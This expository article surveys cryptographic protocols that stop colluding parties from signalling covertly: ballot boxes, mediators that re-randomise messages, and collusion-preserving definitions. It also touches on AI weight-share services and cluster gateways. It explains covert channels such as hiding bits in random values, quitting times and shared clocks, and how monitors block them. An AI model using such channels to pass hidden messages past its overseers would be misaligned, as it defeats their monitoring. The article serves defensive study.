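Private moves cause a different difficulty, because in a real protocol they have to influence some message that other players receive. In the ideal version, a private move goes straight to the trusted party, and an accomplice may learn nothing about it. In the game for Theorem 4, player 1's guess is private, and the trusted party reveals it to player 2 only one time in ten, so a caged player 2 can be right about the second card at most 55% of the time.

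To do better in the real protocol, the cheats agree beforehand on a rule that turns any message into a single bit. Player 1 works out which message each guess, "red" or "black", would produce. If the two messages give different bits, player 1 picks the guess whose bit matches the colour of the second card. When the messages differ, a randomly chosen rule gives them different bits half the time, so player 2 can be right in about 75% of games. If the message goes to player 3 in an envelope, so that player 2 cannot see it, player 1 can conspire with player 3 instead and write the colour of the third card inside.

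Hiding more from the players can make collusion impossible to prevent. A collusion-free protocol exists for ordinary draw poker, where everyone sees which of a player's cards get replaced, but not for a variant where the others learn only how many cards the player replaced. A game designer can get around this by having the trusted party send each player a fresh code for every private move. The player then publicly announces the code for the chosen move. These codes give cheats more room to signal than the original game did, but generally far less than a conventional protocol would.

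Lepinski (2006) noted in his doctoral thesis that many tasks have no collusion-free protocol even with envelopes. Running a language model on weight shares might be one of them, although this is an inference. A service with no fixed limit on prompts resembles a game of unlimited length, and a prompt that the other parties cannot see is a private action. The negative theorems concern particular games, so they don't rule out a collusion-free model service, but Theorem 1 does not cover such a service either. A developer could limit the number of prompts and make them public. The developer would also have to finish the first phase before handing out any weight shares, so that the share holders had nothing to tell each other while they could still hide messages. In 2008, Alwen and colleagues similarly objected that bidders in an auction can hardly be expected to meet before they know what they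 want to bid.

### Ballot boxes instead of cryptography

Players can also remove the choice of messages by physical means. Lepinski and Micali showed in *The Security Power of the Ballot Box* (2005) that players with paper ballots and a ballot box can securely compute any function, regardless of how many of them collude or how much computing power they have. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali applied such tools to games whose players have a stake in the outcome in *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*.

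In one example, a single hidden bit would change how people play. Player 1 knows which of two equally likely situations the players are in, and player 2 does not. If they coordinate correctly, each earns 2 in the first situation and 1 in the second. Otherwise they earn nothing. Without a signal, player 2 does best by always betting on the first situation, which earns each player 1 on average. A one-bit signal from player 1 raises that average to 1.5. A protocol that let player 1 secretly send this bit would no longer implement the same game.

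In the ballot-box protocol, the players sit far apart around a table and speak aloud. They have identical small envelopes, larger envelopes that hold up to five small ones in order, and a ballot box that shuffles whatever they put into it. Five small envelopes represent one bit, which is 0 if they contain the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in that order and 1 if they contain 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. The players can carry out any logical operation by rearranging these sets of five.

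A player who has secretly sealed an input bit has to prove that the envelopes hold one of the two permitted orders:

1. In full view, the player prepares one set of envelopes for 0 and another for 1.
2. The player packs each set into a larger envelope, and the ballot box shuffles the two.
3. The player looks into both sets privately, reseals them, and points to the set that matches the input.
4. To prove the match, the player puts the first envelope of this set together with the first envelope of the input, the second with the second, and so on. The ballot box shuffles the five pairs, and the player opens them all in public.

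If both envelopes in every pair contain the same number, the two sets are equal. The pairs come out in random order, so the other players do not learn whether the bit is 0 or 1. (The proof uses up the envelopes, so the player first makes a copy of the input by a similar method.)

In a simpler version of the protocol, players would choose random orderings of five envelopes and pass them to others. There are 120 orderings, so each choice could carry nearly seven hidden bits. In the actual protocol, the ballot box chooses the orderings. After choosing an input, players can only follow the instructions or abort, a property that Izmalkov and colleagues call *forced action*. If a player seals a wrong number in an envelope, it may go undetected at first, but it will fail to match at a later step.

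Three years later, in *Verifiably Secure Devices*, the same group (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali) pointed out that the ballot box still gave players shared randomness they could use. When a player opens shuffled envelopes in public, everyone sees the same random order, which reveals no secrets but can serve as a shared coin flip.

In one example, two players in separate rooms must each press one of four buttons. One combination pays the first player 100 and the second nothing, and another does the reverse. Almost any mismatch would ruin them both. The organisers use a protocol to send each player a private recommendation. Following these recommendations would earn each player 3.33 on average. But if the protocol also gives the players a shared coin flip, they can ignore the recommendations and use the flip to choose who gets the 100, which earns each of them 50 on average.

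To prevent this, Izmalkov and colleagues hand all the envelopes to a device that performs every operation in the open. Every correct run leaves the same public record, so the players never see a shared random number. A player also cannot halt the computation by leaving with part of it. The coin flip matters only if the players could not agree on random numbers beforehand. The cheats in the 2005 definition can, so they would gain nothing from the coin flip.

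### What the cheats can still do

Cheaters can still signal to each other by winking, coughing or timing their messages, and Lepinski and colleagues expect these channels to be hard to close. They claim only that cheaters can no longer collude through the protocol itself and have to find some external means.

A cheating party can also break the rules openly. Lu (2022) observes in *Security and Privacy of Incentive-Driven Mechanisms* that attackers can always put information into an invalid message if nobody filters the channel. For example, a poker player could read out their hand. The honest players would abort, so the accomplice could not use the information in that game, but a leaked share of model weights would still be useful after the run.

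The physical equipment would also be difficult to build. Alwen and colleagues warned in 2008 that the organisers would have to control how the envelopes travel, when everything happens, whether the envelopes carry marks, and even how warm they are. Complete physical isolation is hard to achieve. Researchers have, for example, reconstructed computer screens from reflections on walls and listened to conversations by measuring the vibrations of window panes with lasers. In *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (2020), Ciampi, Lu and Zikas also count envelopes, ballot boxes and the players' physical presence among assumptions too strong to meet in practice.

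Servers in different data centres cannot exchange paper envelopes, and Alwen and colleagues argue that a ballot box has no digital counterpart either. A physical box shuffles the ballots without anyone knowing the order. On a network, some party would have to choose the order. The players would have to trust that party with every secret the shuffle protects, so they could just as well let it run the whole game.

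## Mediators that stand between the parties and replace their messages

In 2008, Alwen and colleagues proposed a digital intermediary that can destroy hidden messages without needing to be trusted with the parties' secrets. In their *mediated model*, each party's only link is to this *mediator*, which replaces the messages that pass through it.

Under verifiable uniqueness, a party has only one valid message to send. The mediator instead lets the parties choose among many valid messages, then adds its own random numbers to what they send. These overwrite whatever the sender has hidden, so the mediator can destroy a hidden message without finding it.

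The model assumes that the parties cannot communicate except through the mediator. In 2009, Alwen and colleagues described how the Israeli health fund Maccabi arranged this for an auction among insurance companies. The bidders sat in separate rooms at the fund's offices, after a search for mobile phones and other wireless devices. The auctioneer went from room to room, reporting the results of the last round and taking the next bid. Alwen and colleagues suggest that a server could have done the auctioneer's job. With their protocol, the server would not have needed to know the bids, but the fund would still have needed the separate rooms and the search.

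### Refreshing an encrypted message

Some encryption schemes let an outsider replace the random part of an encrypted message without being able to read the message. ElGamal's encryption scheme, a relative of the signature scheme that Simmons used, is one. With the prime 11 and the base 2 again, a recipient whose secret key is 3 has the public key 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. To encrypt the number 5, the sender picks a random number *r* and sends the pair (2<sup>*r*</sup>, 5 × 8<sup>*r*</sup>), both modulo 11. If *r* = 9, the pair is (6, 2).

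A dishonest sender could have tried several values of *r* until the pair carried the hidden bits it wanted, so the mediator picks a random number of its own, say 5. It multiplies the first half of the pair by 2<sup>5</sup> and the second half by 8<sup>5</sup>, both of which equal 10 modulo 11, and passes on (5, 9). The recipient decrypts by cubing the first half and dividing the second half by the result, which gives 5 for both the old pair and the new one. Ten pairs decrypt to 5, and the mediator's random number makes the recipient equally likely to get any of them, whichever one the sender chose.

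Refreshing a message in this way is called *re-randomisation*. It does not change the content, so a sender who is free to choose the number 5 can still use that choice as a signal.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz later used re-randomisation in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* to protect people whose computers have been tampered with. A reverse firewall sits between one person's machine and the network and re-randomises the machine's messages, so that a compromised machine cannot leak secrets in them. A mediator is more powerful because it intercepts everyone's messages and can exchange messages with the parties in any order.

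Long messages are harder to refresh. Public-key encryption is slow, so a sender normally uses it only for a short key, then encrypts the rest of the message under that key with a faster method. An intermediary could refresh the encrypted key but not the rest, and a dishonest sender could choose a key that an eavesdropper already knows. Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* that fixing this would lose the speed advantage, because any encryption method that let an intermediary change the key inside a message would itself amount to public-key encryption.

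Engineers are now designing similar intermediaries for AI data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that fills the free fields in packet headers with jointly generated random bits. The gateway also evens out the timing of packets, which a mediator that only rewrites contents would leave unchanged.

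### Committing through a mediator

Alwen and colleagues began in 2008 with two small tasks for a sender and a receiver. One was to commit to a value and reveal it later. An ordinary commitment depends on a random number, so a dishonest sender can hide bits in it. In the mediated version, the mediator puts the sender's sealed envelope inside one of its own:

1. The sender commits to its message with a random number *r*, gives the commitment to the mediator, and proves that it knows what is inside.
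2. The mediator commits to this commitment with a random number of its own, *r*′, and sends only the outer commitment to the receiver.
3. To open it, the sender gives the message and *r* to the mediator.
4. The mediator passes on the message, and proves in zero knowledge that suitable numbers *r* and *r*′ exist.

With an ordinary commitment, the receiver would check *r* directly. Here the receiver must never see *r*, because the sender could have hidden a message in it, so the receiver gets a proof instead.

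Alwen and colleagues require that neither party can compute anything about the random-looking data the other has received. Preventing the sender from choosing what the receiver sees is not enough. If the sender could later work out even one or two bits of the outer commitment, it could finish the run if those bits matched what it wanted to say and quit if they did not.

In this simple version, the mediator reads the message when the sender opens the commitment. Alwen and colleagues also outline a version in which the sender encrypts the message for the receiver, so the mediator cannot read it. The mediator refreshes the encryption as in the ElGamal example, and further proofs link the encrypted message to the original commitment. The random numbers for refreshing come from a joint coin toss, so a dishonest mediator cannot choose them.

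### Proving through a mediator

The other task was a zero-knowledge proof, in which both sides can hide messages. The standard example is again a network that the prover can colour with three colours. The prover shuffles the colours, commits to the colours at both ends of every connection, and lets the verifier pick one connection. The prover opens those two colours, and the verifier checks that they differ. They repeat this with new shuffles until a prover without a valid colouring would almost certainly have been caught.

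The prover can hide bits in the commitments, and the verifier can hide them in its questions. In a network with 1,000 connections, each question can carry almost ten bits. The protocol repeats the exchange a million times (the square of the number of connections), so a dishonest verifier could send the prover about ten million bits.

To prevent this, the mediator secretly reorders the connections and gives the verifier a commitment to the new order. It wraps each of the prover's commitments in a second commitment before passing it on. When the verifier picks a connection, the mediator asks the prover about the corresponding one in the secret order. The prover opens the commitments to the two colours to the mediator alone. The mediator checks the colours, then proves to the verifier that they differ and that it asked about the right connection.

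The prover now gets a random question regardless of what the verifier picked, and the verifier sees only commitments and proofs that the mediator made. A dishonest mediator learns no more about the colouring than an ordinary verifier would. It also cannot convince an honest verifier that a colouring exists unless it or the prover knows one.

### A general protocol for any number of parties

A year later, Alwen and colleagues showed how to do the same for any number of parties and any function that a computer can feasibly compute. They start from an ordinary MPC protocol in which one party broadcasts a message in each round and the mediator takes part as an additional party. They then replace each broadcast with exchanges between the parties and the mediator:

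1. Each party commits to its input. It then tosses coins jointly with the mediator to get the random numbers it will use. Only the party sees these numbers, but the mediator gets a commitment to them.
2. When it is a party's turn to broadcast, the party and the mediator run a secure two-party computation. The party supplies its input and its random numbers, and the mediator supplies the earlier messages. The computation gives the next message to the mediator and nothing to the party.
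3. The mediator sends every other party a commitment to this message, with fresh random numbers for each of them.
4. After the last round, the mediator runs one more two-party computation with each party, which gives that party its result.

The parties thus run a protocol without seeing any of its messages, even their own. They see only a growing list of commitments to those messages. The coin toss has fixed each party's random numbers, so a dishonest party can't keep redrawing them until they produce a message that encodes a secret signal. Its accomplice couldn't read the message anyway.

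The mediator reads all the messages, but this doesn't reveal any inputs, because the original protocol sends everything by public broadcast and must remain secure even if the mediator and any number of the other parties are corrupt.

These steps are enough if the mediator is honest. Much of the difficulty is keeping the inputs private and the results correct when the mediator is dishonest.

A dishonest mediator could change an honest party's message before passing it on. To prevent this, the two-party computation also signs each message and its round number with the sender's secret signing key. Every later computation checks the signatures on all earlier messages and produces no output if any is invalid. The signatures stay inside the commitments because the parties could otherwise use them to send hidden messages, as in Simmons's example.

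Signatures do not stop a mediator working with a corrupt party from sending different messages to different parties in the same round, because the corrupt party can sign more than one message. Alwen and colleagues prevent this with a procedure they call *mediator broadcast*. The mediator sends each party a commitment to the message, and each party signs the commitment it received and returns the signature. The mediator then sends each party a new commitment to the whole list of commitments and signatures, and proves in zero knowledge that everyone signed for the same message. A dishonest mediator can still leave some honest parties without the message, but it cannot give two honest parties different ones.

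### Quitting as a signal

A party can also signal by choosing which round to quit in. If everyone notices immediately, a party in a protocol with *r* rounds can send about log<sub>2</sub> *r* bits this way, or about ten bits for 1,000 rounds. Thirteen such runs would be enough to send a 128-bit key.

The 2008 definition allowed this leak. In its ideal version, every abort comes with a whole number that all the parties see. Alwen and colleagues believed at the time that no protocol could avoid this, but the 2009 protocol reduces the signal to a single bit that shows whether anyone quit.

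It does so with dummy messages. Suppose a party quits in round 378. The mediator has no message to pass on and can't forge the party's signature, so it sends everyone a commitment to a dummy, such as a string of zeros. (Genuine messages start with a 1, so nobody can confuse the two once the commitments are opened.) A commitment hides its content, so the other parties can't tell this one from the earlier ones.

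In round 379, the next party runs its two-party computation with the mediator as usual. Because the earlier messages include a dummy, the computation outputs nothing to the mediator, which then sends out another dummy. This continues until the last round, when the final computations detect the dummies and output no results. The parties then know that somebody quit, but not who, how many, or when.

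A party also has to decide whether to quit without knowing its result, because it gets that result in its own final computation with the mediator, when it can no longer stop the others from getting theirs.

Even one bit per run adds up if the parties run the protocol often. One party could send an accomplice a 128-bit key over 128 runs by making a run fail for each 1 and letting it finish for each 0. About 64 runs would fail, which would be hard to overlook, and the mediator can see whose computation failed first. With the older protocols, a party could send the same key in 13 failed runs.

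The dummy messages hide when a party quits, but not how far the protocol has progressed. Alwen and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that revealing progress matters when several protocols run at the same time.

### Honest and dishonest mediators

The security guarantee has two parts, and which one applies depends on whether the mediator is honest. If the mediator is honest, the protocol is collusion-free, even when all the other parties are corrupt. In the 2008 paper's example, two corrupt parties who have never been in contact cannot use a run of the protocol to exchange phone numbers.

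If the mediator is dishonest, it can carry any message between corrupt parties, so no protocol can be collusion-free. The parties then have what the 2012 paper calls *fallback security*, the ordinary MPC guarantee against a monolithic adversary, who also controls the mediator.

| | Honest mediator | Dishonest mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between corrupt parties | only what the function's results reveal, plus one bit for quitting | unlimited |
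| Honest parties' inputs | private, apart from what the results reveal | private, apart from what the results reveal |
| Results that honest parties receive | correct | correct |
| Delivery of results | fails for everyone if any party quits during the run | the mediator can withhold them |

The parties must therefore trust the mediator to keep them apart and deliver the results fairly, but they don't have to trust it to keep their inputs private or compute correctly. In the spectrum auctions, the FCC would be a natural mediator. It wants to prevent collusion because collusion lowers its revenue, and an FCC insider who wanted to leak bids could not read them.

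Alwen and colleagues argued in 2008 that relying on a mediator requires no more trust than other protocols do. Many protocols assume private channels that an attacker can neither read nor alter, or a ballot box that shuffles correctly, and their security proofs often don't cover what happens if these assumptions fail. The mediated model treats the channel as a party that may be corrupt, and its proofs cover what remains secure if it is.

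By 2012, the main criticism of the model had become that it assumed too much of the mediator. A mediator has to control everything that every corrupt party sends or receives, whereas a private channel only has to protect the messages that two honest parties send over it. A single corrupt mediator also destroys collusion-freeness completely.

### How a mediator can split the parties

Parties who communicate only through the mediator cannot easily tell who else is taking part. A dishonest mediator could split them into groups, run the protocol separately with each group, and impersonate the parties outside it.

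Suppose five companies want to know their total sales without revealing their individual figures. The mediator runs the protocol with company A while pretending to be the other four, and enters zero for each of them. The total is then A's figure, and the mediator learns it because it receives the result meant for the other four. It can do the same to each of the other companies. Every run computes the correct sum of its inputs, so correctness alone does not prevent the attack.

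To prevent it, honest parties need some way to recognise each other's signatures. The 2009 paper considers two ways to set this up.

With a *trusted PKI* (public-key infrastructure), someone other than the mediator gives all parties the same list of public keys. The keys need not be well made. But a party could hide a message in its public key, because the key looks random and all the others see it. Alwen and colleagues reply that the parties can create their keys before they receive their inputs, or even before anyone has chosen the function to compute, when they have little to tell each other. Parties who already know each other by then could have talked without using the keys.

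With a *mediated PKI*, the parties send their keys to the mediator, which gives each party separate commitments to all the keys. No party sees another's key, so the keys cannot carry hidden messages between them. However, the mediator must be honest during this step, even if it cheats later. If it gives the parties commitments to different keys, it can split the parties as before.

The 2008 paper relied on a similar assumption, for instance that the mediator posts all the keys on a public board. Its protocol also required each party to derive its key from a joint coin toss with the mediator, because a dishonest party might otherwise choose a weak key that an accomplice could break.

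The choice between the two PKIs depends on whom the parties would rather trust at the start. An outside authority protects them from the mediator but gives corrupt parties a small opportunity to signal. The mediated version removes that opportunity but leaves the parties exposed if the mediator is dishonest from the beginning. Under either PKI, the mediator can still enter an accomplice as an additional party with a valid key. In the example, four accomplices would be enough to reveal company A's sales, so A also has to know that the keys on the list belong to real competitors.

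### What mediation costs

Alwen and colleagues proved in 2009 that a collusion-free protocol exists for every feasible function, provided that a slightly stronger kind of trapdoor permutation exists. They did not design the protocol for speed, and counting its steps gives a rough idea of how much work it takes. The table assumes *n* parties besides the mediator and an original protocol with *r* rounds, where the mediator broadcasts only in the last round.

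| Step | Two-party computations | With 5 parties and 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to inputs and tossing coins | 2*n* | 10 |
| Computing the next message | *r* − 1 | 999 |
| Mediator broadcast | at least 4*nr* | 20,000 |
| Delivering the results | *n* | 5 |
| Total | at least 4*nr* + 3*n* + *r* − 1 | 21,014 |

Mediator broadcast accounts for most of the total. For each message, the mediator must make two commitments to every party, obtain a signature and give a proof, and the protocol carries out each of these steps as a secure two-party computation.

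Each computation also takes several messages. If each took four and they ran one after another, 1,000 rounds would become about 84,000. With a delay of 10 milliseconds per message, the time spent waiting for messages would rise from ten seconds to 14 minutes. Serving all five parties in parallel would reduce this to a little over three minutes, but the proof of collusion-freeness covers only computations that run in sequence.

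A dishonest mediator can depart from that sequence by running many computations with the honest parties at once, and it can try to use what it learns in one against another. The two-party method therefore has to stay secure even if every copy in the protocol runs at the same time, which means at least 21,014 copies in the example. This rules out simpler methods that are secure only when one copy runs alone.

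The computations also get longer as the run goes on, because each one has to open all the earlier messages and check their signatures. Over 1,000 rounds, the computations that produce the next message open about half a million commitments, and doubling the number of rounds would quadruple that total. All of these openings happen inside secure computation, where even simple operations are slow.

In 2008, Alwen and colleagues wrote that any modern router could do the mediator's work, since many routers already perform similar cryptographic operations on the data they relay. That seems plausible for a mediator that only wraps one commitment in another and gives a short proof. But the mediator in the general protocol participates fully in thousands of secure computations, so it would need to be a powerful server.

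## Collusion preservation when the parties already have an outside channel

The mediated protocols of 2008 and 2009 keep corrupt parties from colluding, assuming the mediator is their only link. Alwen and colleagues showed in 2012 that if two of these parties can also exchange one short text message, they can gain more than that message, because a protocol that is harmless when the parties are isolated may enlarge a channel they already have. A protocol that never does this is *collusion-preserving*.

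### A ticket that doubles a message

Take any collusion-free protocol that runs through a mediator, and give the mediator two extra features:

1. Party 1 may hand in a 256-bit message. The mediator draws a random 128-bit number, gives it to party 1, and stores the message under it.
2. Party 2 may hand in a 128-bit number. If it matches the stored number, the mediator gives party 2 the message. Otherwise nothing happens.

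Party 2 can retrieve party 1's message only by submitting the random number that party 1 received for it. If the parties have no outside channel, party 2 can only guess the number, and each guess succeeds with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>. The new protocol is therefore still collusion-free. In the proof, party 1's simulator answers the message with a random number that it generates itself, and party 2's simulator ignores every number it receives.

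Now suppose an outside channel can carry 128 bits from party 1 to party 2. Party 1 sends the ticket, party 2 redeems it, and 256 bits have passed between them. Alwen and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the example works even if the ideal functionality does nothing, so none of the extra bits comes from the task itself.

The doubling is only for illustration. The mediator could also store a gigabyte under the same ticket. Nobody would add such a feature to a protocol on purpose, but a file server that hands out secret download links works much the same way.

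The parties could also send the 128 bits without a telephone, by hiding them in the messages of another protocol they are running at the same time. Two protocols that look acceptable separately can then leak more together than the sum of their separate leaks.

Smaller protocols inside a larger one cause a related problem. Suppose that, as part of a three-party protocol, each pair runs a small envelope protocol of the kind Lepinski and Izmalkov designed. These small protocols need an honest party to watch, so if parties 1 and 2 are both corrupt, they can communicate freely in theirs. Izmalkov's group avoided this by having every party watch every part of the computation, which Alwen and colleagues say scales badly.

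### The definition

The 2012 definition models outside channels with an *environment*, a program that chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs, and can exchange messages with each adversary while the protocol is running. At the end, it outputs a guess about whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal version. The split adversaries cannot contact each other directly, but the environment can relay all, some, or none of what they send it. It therefore represents every other way of communicating, including telephones and other protocols.

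Let π be a protocol for *n* parties, and let *R* be the *resource* it runs on, meaning whatever carries the parties' messages, such as a mediator. Let *F* be the ideal functionality, *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*n*</sub> the split adversaries and *Z* the environment. The protocol realises *F* in a collusion-preserving way if there are efficient procedures Sim<sub>1</sub>, …, Sim<sub>*n*</sub> such that, for all efficient *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*n*</sub> and *Z*,

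EXEC(π, *R*; *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*n*</sub>; *Z*) ≈ EXEC(*F*; Sim<sub>1</sub>(*A*<sub>1</sub>), …, Sim<sub>*n*</sub>(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>); *Z*).

EXEC is the environment's final output, and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. The formula means that for every set of split adversaries and every environment, the real run and the simulated ideal run look alike. Each simulator depends only on the program of its own adversary, as in the 2009 definition.

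The formula omits the public setup, such as a list of registered keys, which must be the same on both sides. If the setup is a public random string, for example, two corrupt parties could report it to the environment, but two isolated simulators without access to it would have no way to invent the same string. Alwen and colleagues therefore started from the GUC framework, which Canetti, Dodis and colleagues introduced in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup*. In GUC, the setup exists in the ideal version too, but the adversary is assumed to be monolithic.

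In a proof, it is enough to consider adversaries that only carry messages between the environment and the resource, because the environment can do any other computation an adversary would do.

### Counting the bits

The definition does not fix the size of the outside channel, so suppose the environment carries at most *c* bits from one adversary to another. In the ideal version, the simulators have those *c* bits plus the *d* bits that the ideal functionality lets through. If the adversaries could send more than *c* + *d* bits in the real protocol, the simulators could not imitate them, and the environment could distinguish the two versions. A collusion-preserving protocol therefore gives the adversaries no communication beyond the *c* bits they already had and the *d* bits the ideal functionality allows.

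The ticket protocol fails this test. The environment gives adversary 1 a random 256-bit message, carries the 128-bit ticket to adversary 2, and checks whether adversary 2 returns the message. In the real protocol it always does, but in the ideal version adversary 2's simulator must produce 256 random bits from the 128 it received, and it succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>−128</sup>.

Collusion-freeness is the special case in which the environment takes no part in the run and only examines the results afterwards. At the other extreme, the environment may relay everything between the adversaries. They can then act as one, so the protocol provides only the ordinary guarantee against a monolithic adversary.

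The ideal functionality's share, *d*, can be large. Alwen and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose all the bidders are colluding, and one wants to send another the number 700,000. The sender bids 700,000, the receiver bids 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>), and everyone else bids zero. The receiver wins, has to pay 700,000, and so learns the number. This transmits 20 bits even if only the winner learns the price, and higher bids could transmit more. In a secret ballot with eight candidates and a public result, the sender can transmit three bits by voting while everyone else abstains.

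The definition gives the parties exactly one instance of the functionality, because even one bit per run adds up. Ordinary composable definitions usually allow any number. With a monolithic adversary, the number of instances makes no difference because the corrupt parties already share everything.

Collusion preservation holds under composition because the environment can stand for any other protocol. Designers can replace an ideal functionality inside a larger protocol with a collusion-preserving protocol without letting colluders do more than they could before. Alwen and colleagues proved this for any combination of protocols that share only the public setup. Neither the 2008 nor the 2009 paper had claimed this.

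### Why ordinary networks are not enough

Alwen and colleagues also asked what a communication resource needs to support collusion-preserving protocols for every reasonable task. They found three necessary properties and proved each by considering the case where all the parties are corrupt. This case arises when two corrupt parties run a small protocol between themselves.

To implement an ideal functionality, a resource must isolate corrupt parties at least as well as the functionality does. The proof uses a deliberately weak channel, which delivers a message only if every other party agrees and lets the adversaries at both ends alter it. If colluders can send *c* bits this way through the resource and at most *d* bits through the ideal functionality, then *c* must not exceed *d*. The eight-candidate ballot lets through three bits, so a resource that lets through four cannot implement it.

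Broadcast fails this test because a party can broadcast as much as it likes. A network of private lines between the parties also fails, even if the lines are encrypted. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but here the sender and receiver are colluding.

The resource has to make random choices of its own. Suppose two parties want to toss a coin using a resource with no randomness, which takes one bit from each and returns 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The coin is fair as long as either party picks its bit at random. But if both are corrupt, party 1 can always enter 0, and the result is then whatever bit party 2 entered. This lets party 2 send party 1 one bit, which an ideal coin toss would not allow. The general proof works the same way. With party 1's random numbers fixed, party 2 can find two sets of random numbers that lead to different results, and it signals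 by choosing between them.

No fixed resource can serve every task, so someone has to program the resource for each one. Suppose a resource supported both a protocol for a one-bit channel and a protocol for a two-bit channel. Corrupt parties who were supposed to have only the one-bit channel could run the two-bit protocol instead and send two bits. A mediator therefore cannot be a general-purpose relay that knows nothing about what the parties are computing.

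A mediator can have all three properties, and Alwen and colleagues regard it as one of the simplest digital resources that does. They showed what a resource needs, but did not prove that nothing simpler than a mediator would work. Their results leave open whether another design could meet the same conditions with less power over the parties.

### Sharing each party's state with the mediator

A trivial collusion-preserving protocol makes the mediator the trusted party. The parties give it their inputs, and it computes the result. But a dishonest mediator would know every input and could make up the results. Alwen and colleagues therefore also required fallback security, now in a composable form and with any resource in place of the mediator.

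Their main theorem is that this is possible for every efficient functionality whose behaviour does not depend on which parties are corrupt and which lets any corrupt party abort the run for everyone. The ideal version also has to coordinate when results come out, for reasons explained below. The concrete version requires a registry in which each party has recorded a public key and knows the matching secret key. The proof assumes that the set of corrupt parties is fixed from the start and that the hardness assumption behind ElGamal encryption holds.

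The construction starts from an ordinary protocol that is already secure over an insecure network. The mediator runs this protocol "in its head", with one imaginary copy of each party. The state of a copy consists of the party's input, its random numbers, the messages received so far and the current round number. The real party and the mediator each hold part of this state:

| Part of the state | Real party | Mediator |
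|---|---|---|
| Input and random numbers | can open them | holds commitments |
| Messages received and round number | holds commitments | can open them |

Neither side can run the copy alone, so they do it together:

1. The party enters its input into a secure two-party computation with the mediator. The computation draws the random numbers and gives each side its half of the starting state.
2. In each round, both sides enter their halves into another two-party computation, and the mediator adds the messages that have arrived for this copy. The computation checks that the halves match, works out the copy's next messages and gives them to the mediator. Both sides also receive a fresh version of their halves.
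3. Once every party has done this, the mediator delivers the messages to the other copies and moves on to the next round.
4. In the last round, the computation gives the party its result. Until then, the party gets only an empty answer.

If a party enters a wrong half, the computation replaces the copy's outgoing messages with abort messages, which spread through the imaginary run. As in the 2009 protocol, the other parties learn of the abort only at the end, so a party can signal at most one bit by quitting.

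Fallback security follows from how each copy's state is split between the mediator and the party. A dishonest mediator can't open the inputs, and it can't change a copy's state without the party's half. It can read, drop and alter the messages between the copies, but any hostile network could do the same, and the original protocol was already secure over such a network. To cover every possible malicious resource, Alwen and colleagues only had to examine the worst one, which forwards everything to a single adversary and lets that adversary send anything to anyone.

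This design is simpler than the one from 2009. The original protocol authenticates its own messages, so the mediator no longer needs the extra signatures or the elaborate broadcast procedure that made up most of the earlier overhead. With five parties and 1,000 rounds, the design requires 5 two-party computations for the inputs and 5,000 for the rounds.

Each of those computations is heavy, however. The state has a place for every message a party could receive, so four senders and 1,000 rounds require 4,000 places. Each computation makes new commitments for all of them, including the empty ones. The whole run requires about 20 million commitments, all made inside secure computation. An engineer could probably store the state more compactly, but the paper shows that such protocols exist without optimizing their speed. Slides by Alwen and colleagues list efficient constructions for auctions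 among the open problems.

### Hiding how far the run has got

The construction makes all those new commitments because of *synchronization pollution*, a problem that Alwen and colleagues first identified and named. A protocol with several stages can give corrupt parties a shared clock even if it carries no hidden messages. For example, two bidders in separate rooms without watches can agree beforehand to change their behaviour in another auction when the protocol reaches stage five, if both can see which stage it has reached. The ideal functionality, which takes the inputs and returns a result, would not have given them that signal.

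The same problem shows up in the proof. Suppose a protocol needs two rounds. The environment lets every party act once, and nobody has a result yet. It lets them all act again, and the results appear. In the ideal version, the result is ready as soon as the inputs are in, so the simulators have to hold it back until it would appear in the real protocol. But a simulator whose own party has acted twice has no information about whether the other parties have acted even once.

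This did not matter for collusion-freeness, because the simulators could produce their records after the run, but it does matter when the environment observes the run as it happens. The envelope and ballot-box protocols have many publicly visible steps, and the 2009 protocol also lets corrupt parties see what stage it has reached.

Alwen and colleagues addressed the problem by changing both the real protocol and the ideal version. In the real protocol, they hid the progress of the run from the parties. A party may contact the mediator several times in one round. The extra computations don't change the state but still produce new commitments, so the party can't tell whether the round has advanced. In the ideal version, they added a wrapper around the functionality to withhold the results until every party has acted a certain number of times. One of the simulators chooses this number at the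 start to match the length of the real protocol.

With these changes, the parties can synchronise only on the delivery of the results. Alwen and colleagues were surprised that such small changes were enough. They believed theirs was the first protocol to hide everything about its progress except that delivery, even when all the parties are corrupt and the environment combines what they see.

The wrapper lets a corrupt party stall, which delays the results for everyone, and an accomplice who counts its own attempts may be able to read a message from the delay. The wrapped functionality allows the same delay, so the definition does not treat it as a leak. This seems reasonable for a theorem, but anyone who wants to close timing channels in a real system would have to do so separately.

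### Replacing the trusted party in a game

Economists often design games around a trusted party, such as an auctioneer, and study the games' equilibria. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. When ordinary MPC protocols replace the trusted party, they can preserve Nash equilibria, but not equilibria that also depend on players being unable to collude, because players can use hidden messages to form coalitions.

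A collusion-preserving protocol preserves the equilibria of the original game. Alwen and colleagues proved that a game with a trusted party (the ideal game) has a matching game played through the protocol and the mediator (the real game). Players can translate their strategies between the two games without consulting anyone, and the payoffs stay essentially the same. To go from the ideal game to the real one, a player makes the same moves and the protocol turns them into messages. In the other direction, the simulator turns whatever the player does in the protocol into moves in the ideal game. If someone could gain by deviating in the protocol, the simulator would therefore give them a profitable deviation in the ideal game, which an equilibrium rules out.

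An economist could therefore design an auction as if the auctioneer were honest, then run it through a mediator whom the bidders trust only to stop them from communicating with each other and to deliver the results fairly.

The result also covers several games played at once, which is where composition becomes useful. A telecom company might bid at the same time for a patent on a new wireless technology and for the spectrum needed to use that technology. The patent is worth much less without the spectrum, so analyzing each auction in isolation would miss how the company's strategy in one depends on the other.

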